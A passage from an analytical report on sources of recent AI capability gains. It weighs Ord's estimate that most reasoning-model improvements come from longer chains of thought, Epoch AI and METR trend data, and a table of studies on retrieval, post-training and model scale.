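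The reasoning model's scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord extended this line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the two models at that length is the gain without longer thinking, and the rest of the improvement comes from the extra tokens:

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
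|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the gains were split about evenly between training and extra thinking. They turned off the model's reasoning and attributed the remaining gain to training. Ord points out that the model still wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's, so turning off reasoning didn't remove all the extra thinking.

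Critics object that Ord's result depends on one pair of models from one company, Anthropic, which may have changed more than the reinforcement learning between them. Ord replies that an improved base model would make reinforcement learning's share of the gains even smaller. Another objection is that the extra thinking may be needed only temporarily, since a developer can train the next model on the best long answers until it reaches the same results in fewer tokens.

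The percentages also depend on the order of the calculation. Ord counts the gain from training first and attributes the rest to longer reasoning. But the older model might have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, because it hadn't learned to use them. In that case, counting longer reasoning first would attribute all 34 points gained on MATH to training. Qiu mentions averaging over the possible orders when two changes reinforce each other. If the older model would have gained nothing, the average attributes 20 points to training and 14 to longer reasoning, which lowers longer reasoning's share from 82% to 41%. Testing this would require running the older model at the greater length.

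None of these calculations includes a larger model. Ignoring attention, writing 30 times as many tokens takes about as much compute as running a model with 30 times as many active parameters at the original length. A fair comparison would therefore set the long-thinking model against a very large one.

### Faster progress, many possible causes

By two broad measures, AI has improved faster since 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over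 the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which would slow the recent trend slightly.

Tillman thinks test-time scaling, mainly through long chains of reasoning, has probably caused the faster rise in Epoch AI's index. This is plausible, but the index can't be used to confirm it. The rise sped up in April 2024, about five months before the advance in post-training that Epoch AI dates to around September. The April date comes from a fitted curve and could easily be wrong by a few months, so the gap doesn't rule out his explanation.

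Laboratories also lengthened context windows, bought environments, improved their data and harnesses, and spent more on computing over the same period. Because the leading companies did most of this at about the same time, there is no comparison group that left one of the changes out. The trends are therefore the weakest evidence here about causes:

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Result | What remains confounded |
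|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Size of the text store | Total training computing | Better scores with a store; 7B beat 13B on two fact tests | Running costs, extra data, unfinished training runs |
| Fang and colleagues | Retrieval on or off | Model and text collections | Worth 2.9 to 7.2 times the pretraining on MMLU | Running costs, fitted curve |
| *To Memorize or to Retrieve* | Parameters, pretraining and store size | Benchmarks | Smaller models usually gained more | Results differ by benchmark |
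| *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* | Training after pretraining | Base model and size | Large gains over the base; beat three larger models on 5 of 16 tests | Unequal tools, stronger teachers, trajectory length |
| *Sage-A1.5* | Further training | Parameters | Average gain of 6.7 points on 22 tests | New data, extra rounds at run time |
| *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* | Reinforcement learning | 14B base model | Reached the range of a 235B model, but not of a trillion-parameter one | Larger models lacked the same training |
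| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Division between pretraining and reinforcement learning | Model size and total computing | Best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget | Very small models |
| Kourabi and Patel | OpenAI's post-training | Base model, according to the analysts | 18 months of progress | Unconfirmed base, longer reasoning, other improvements |
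| Ord | Training and answer length | Base model, by assumption | 63% to 92% of gains from longer reasoning | One pair of models, order of calculation |
| METR and Epoch AI | Release date | Method of measurement | Faster progress since 2024 | Everything else that changed |
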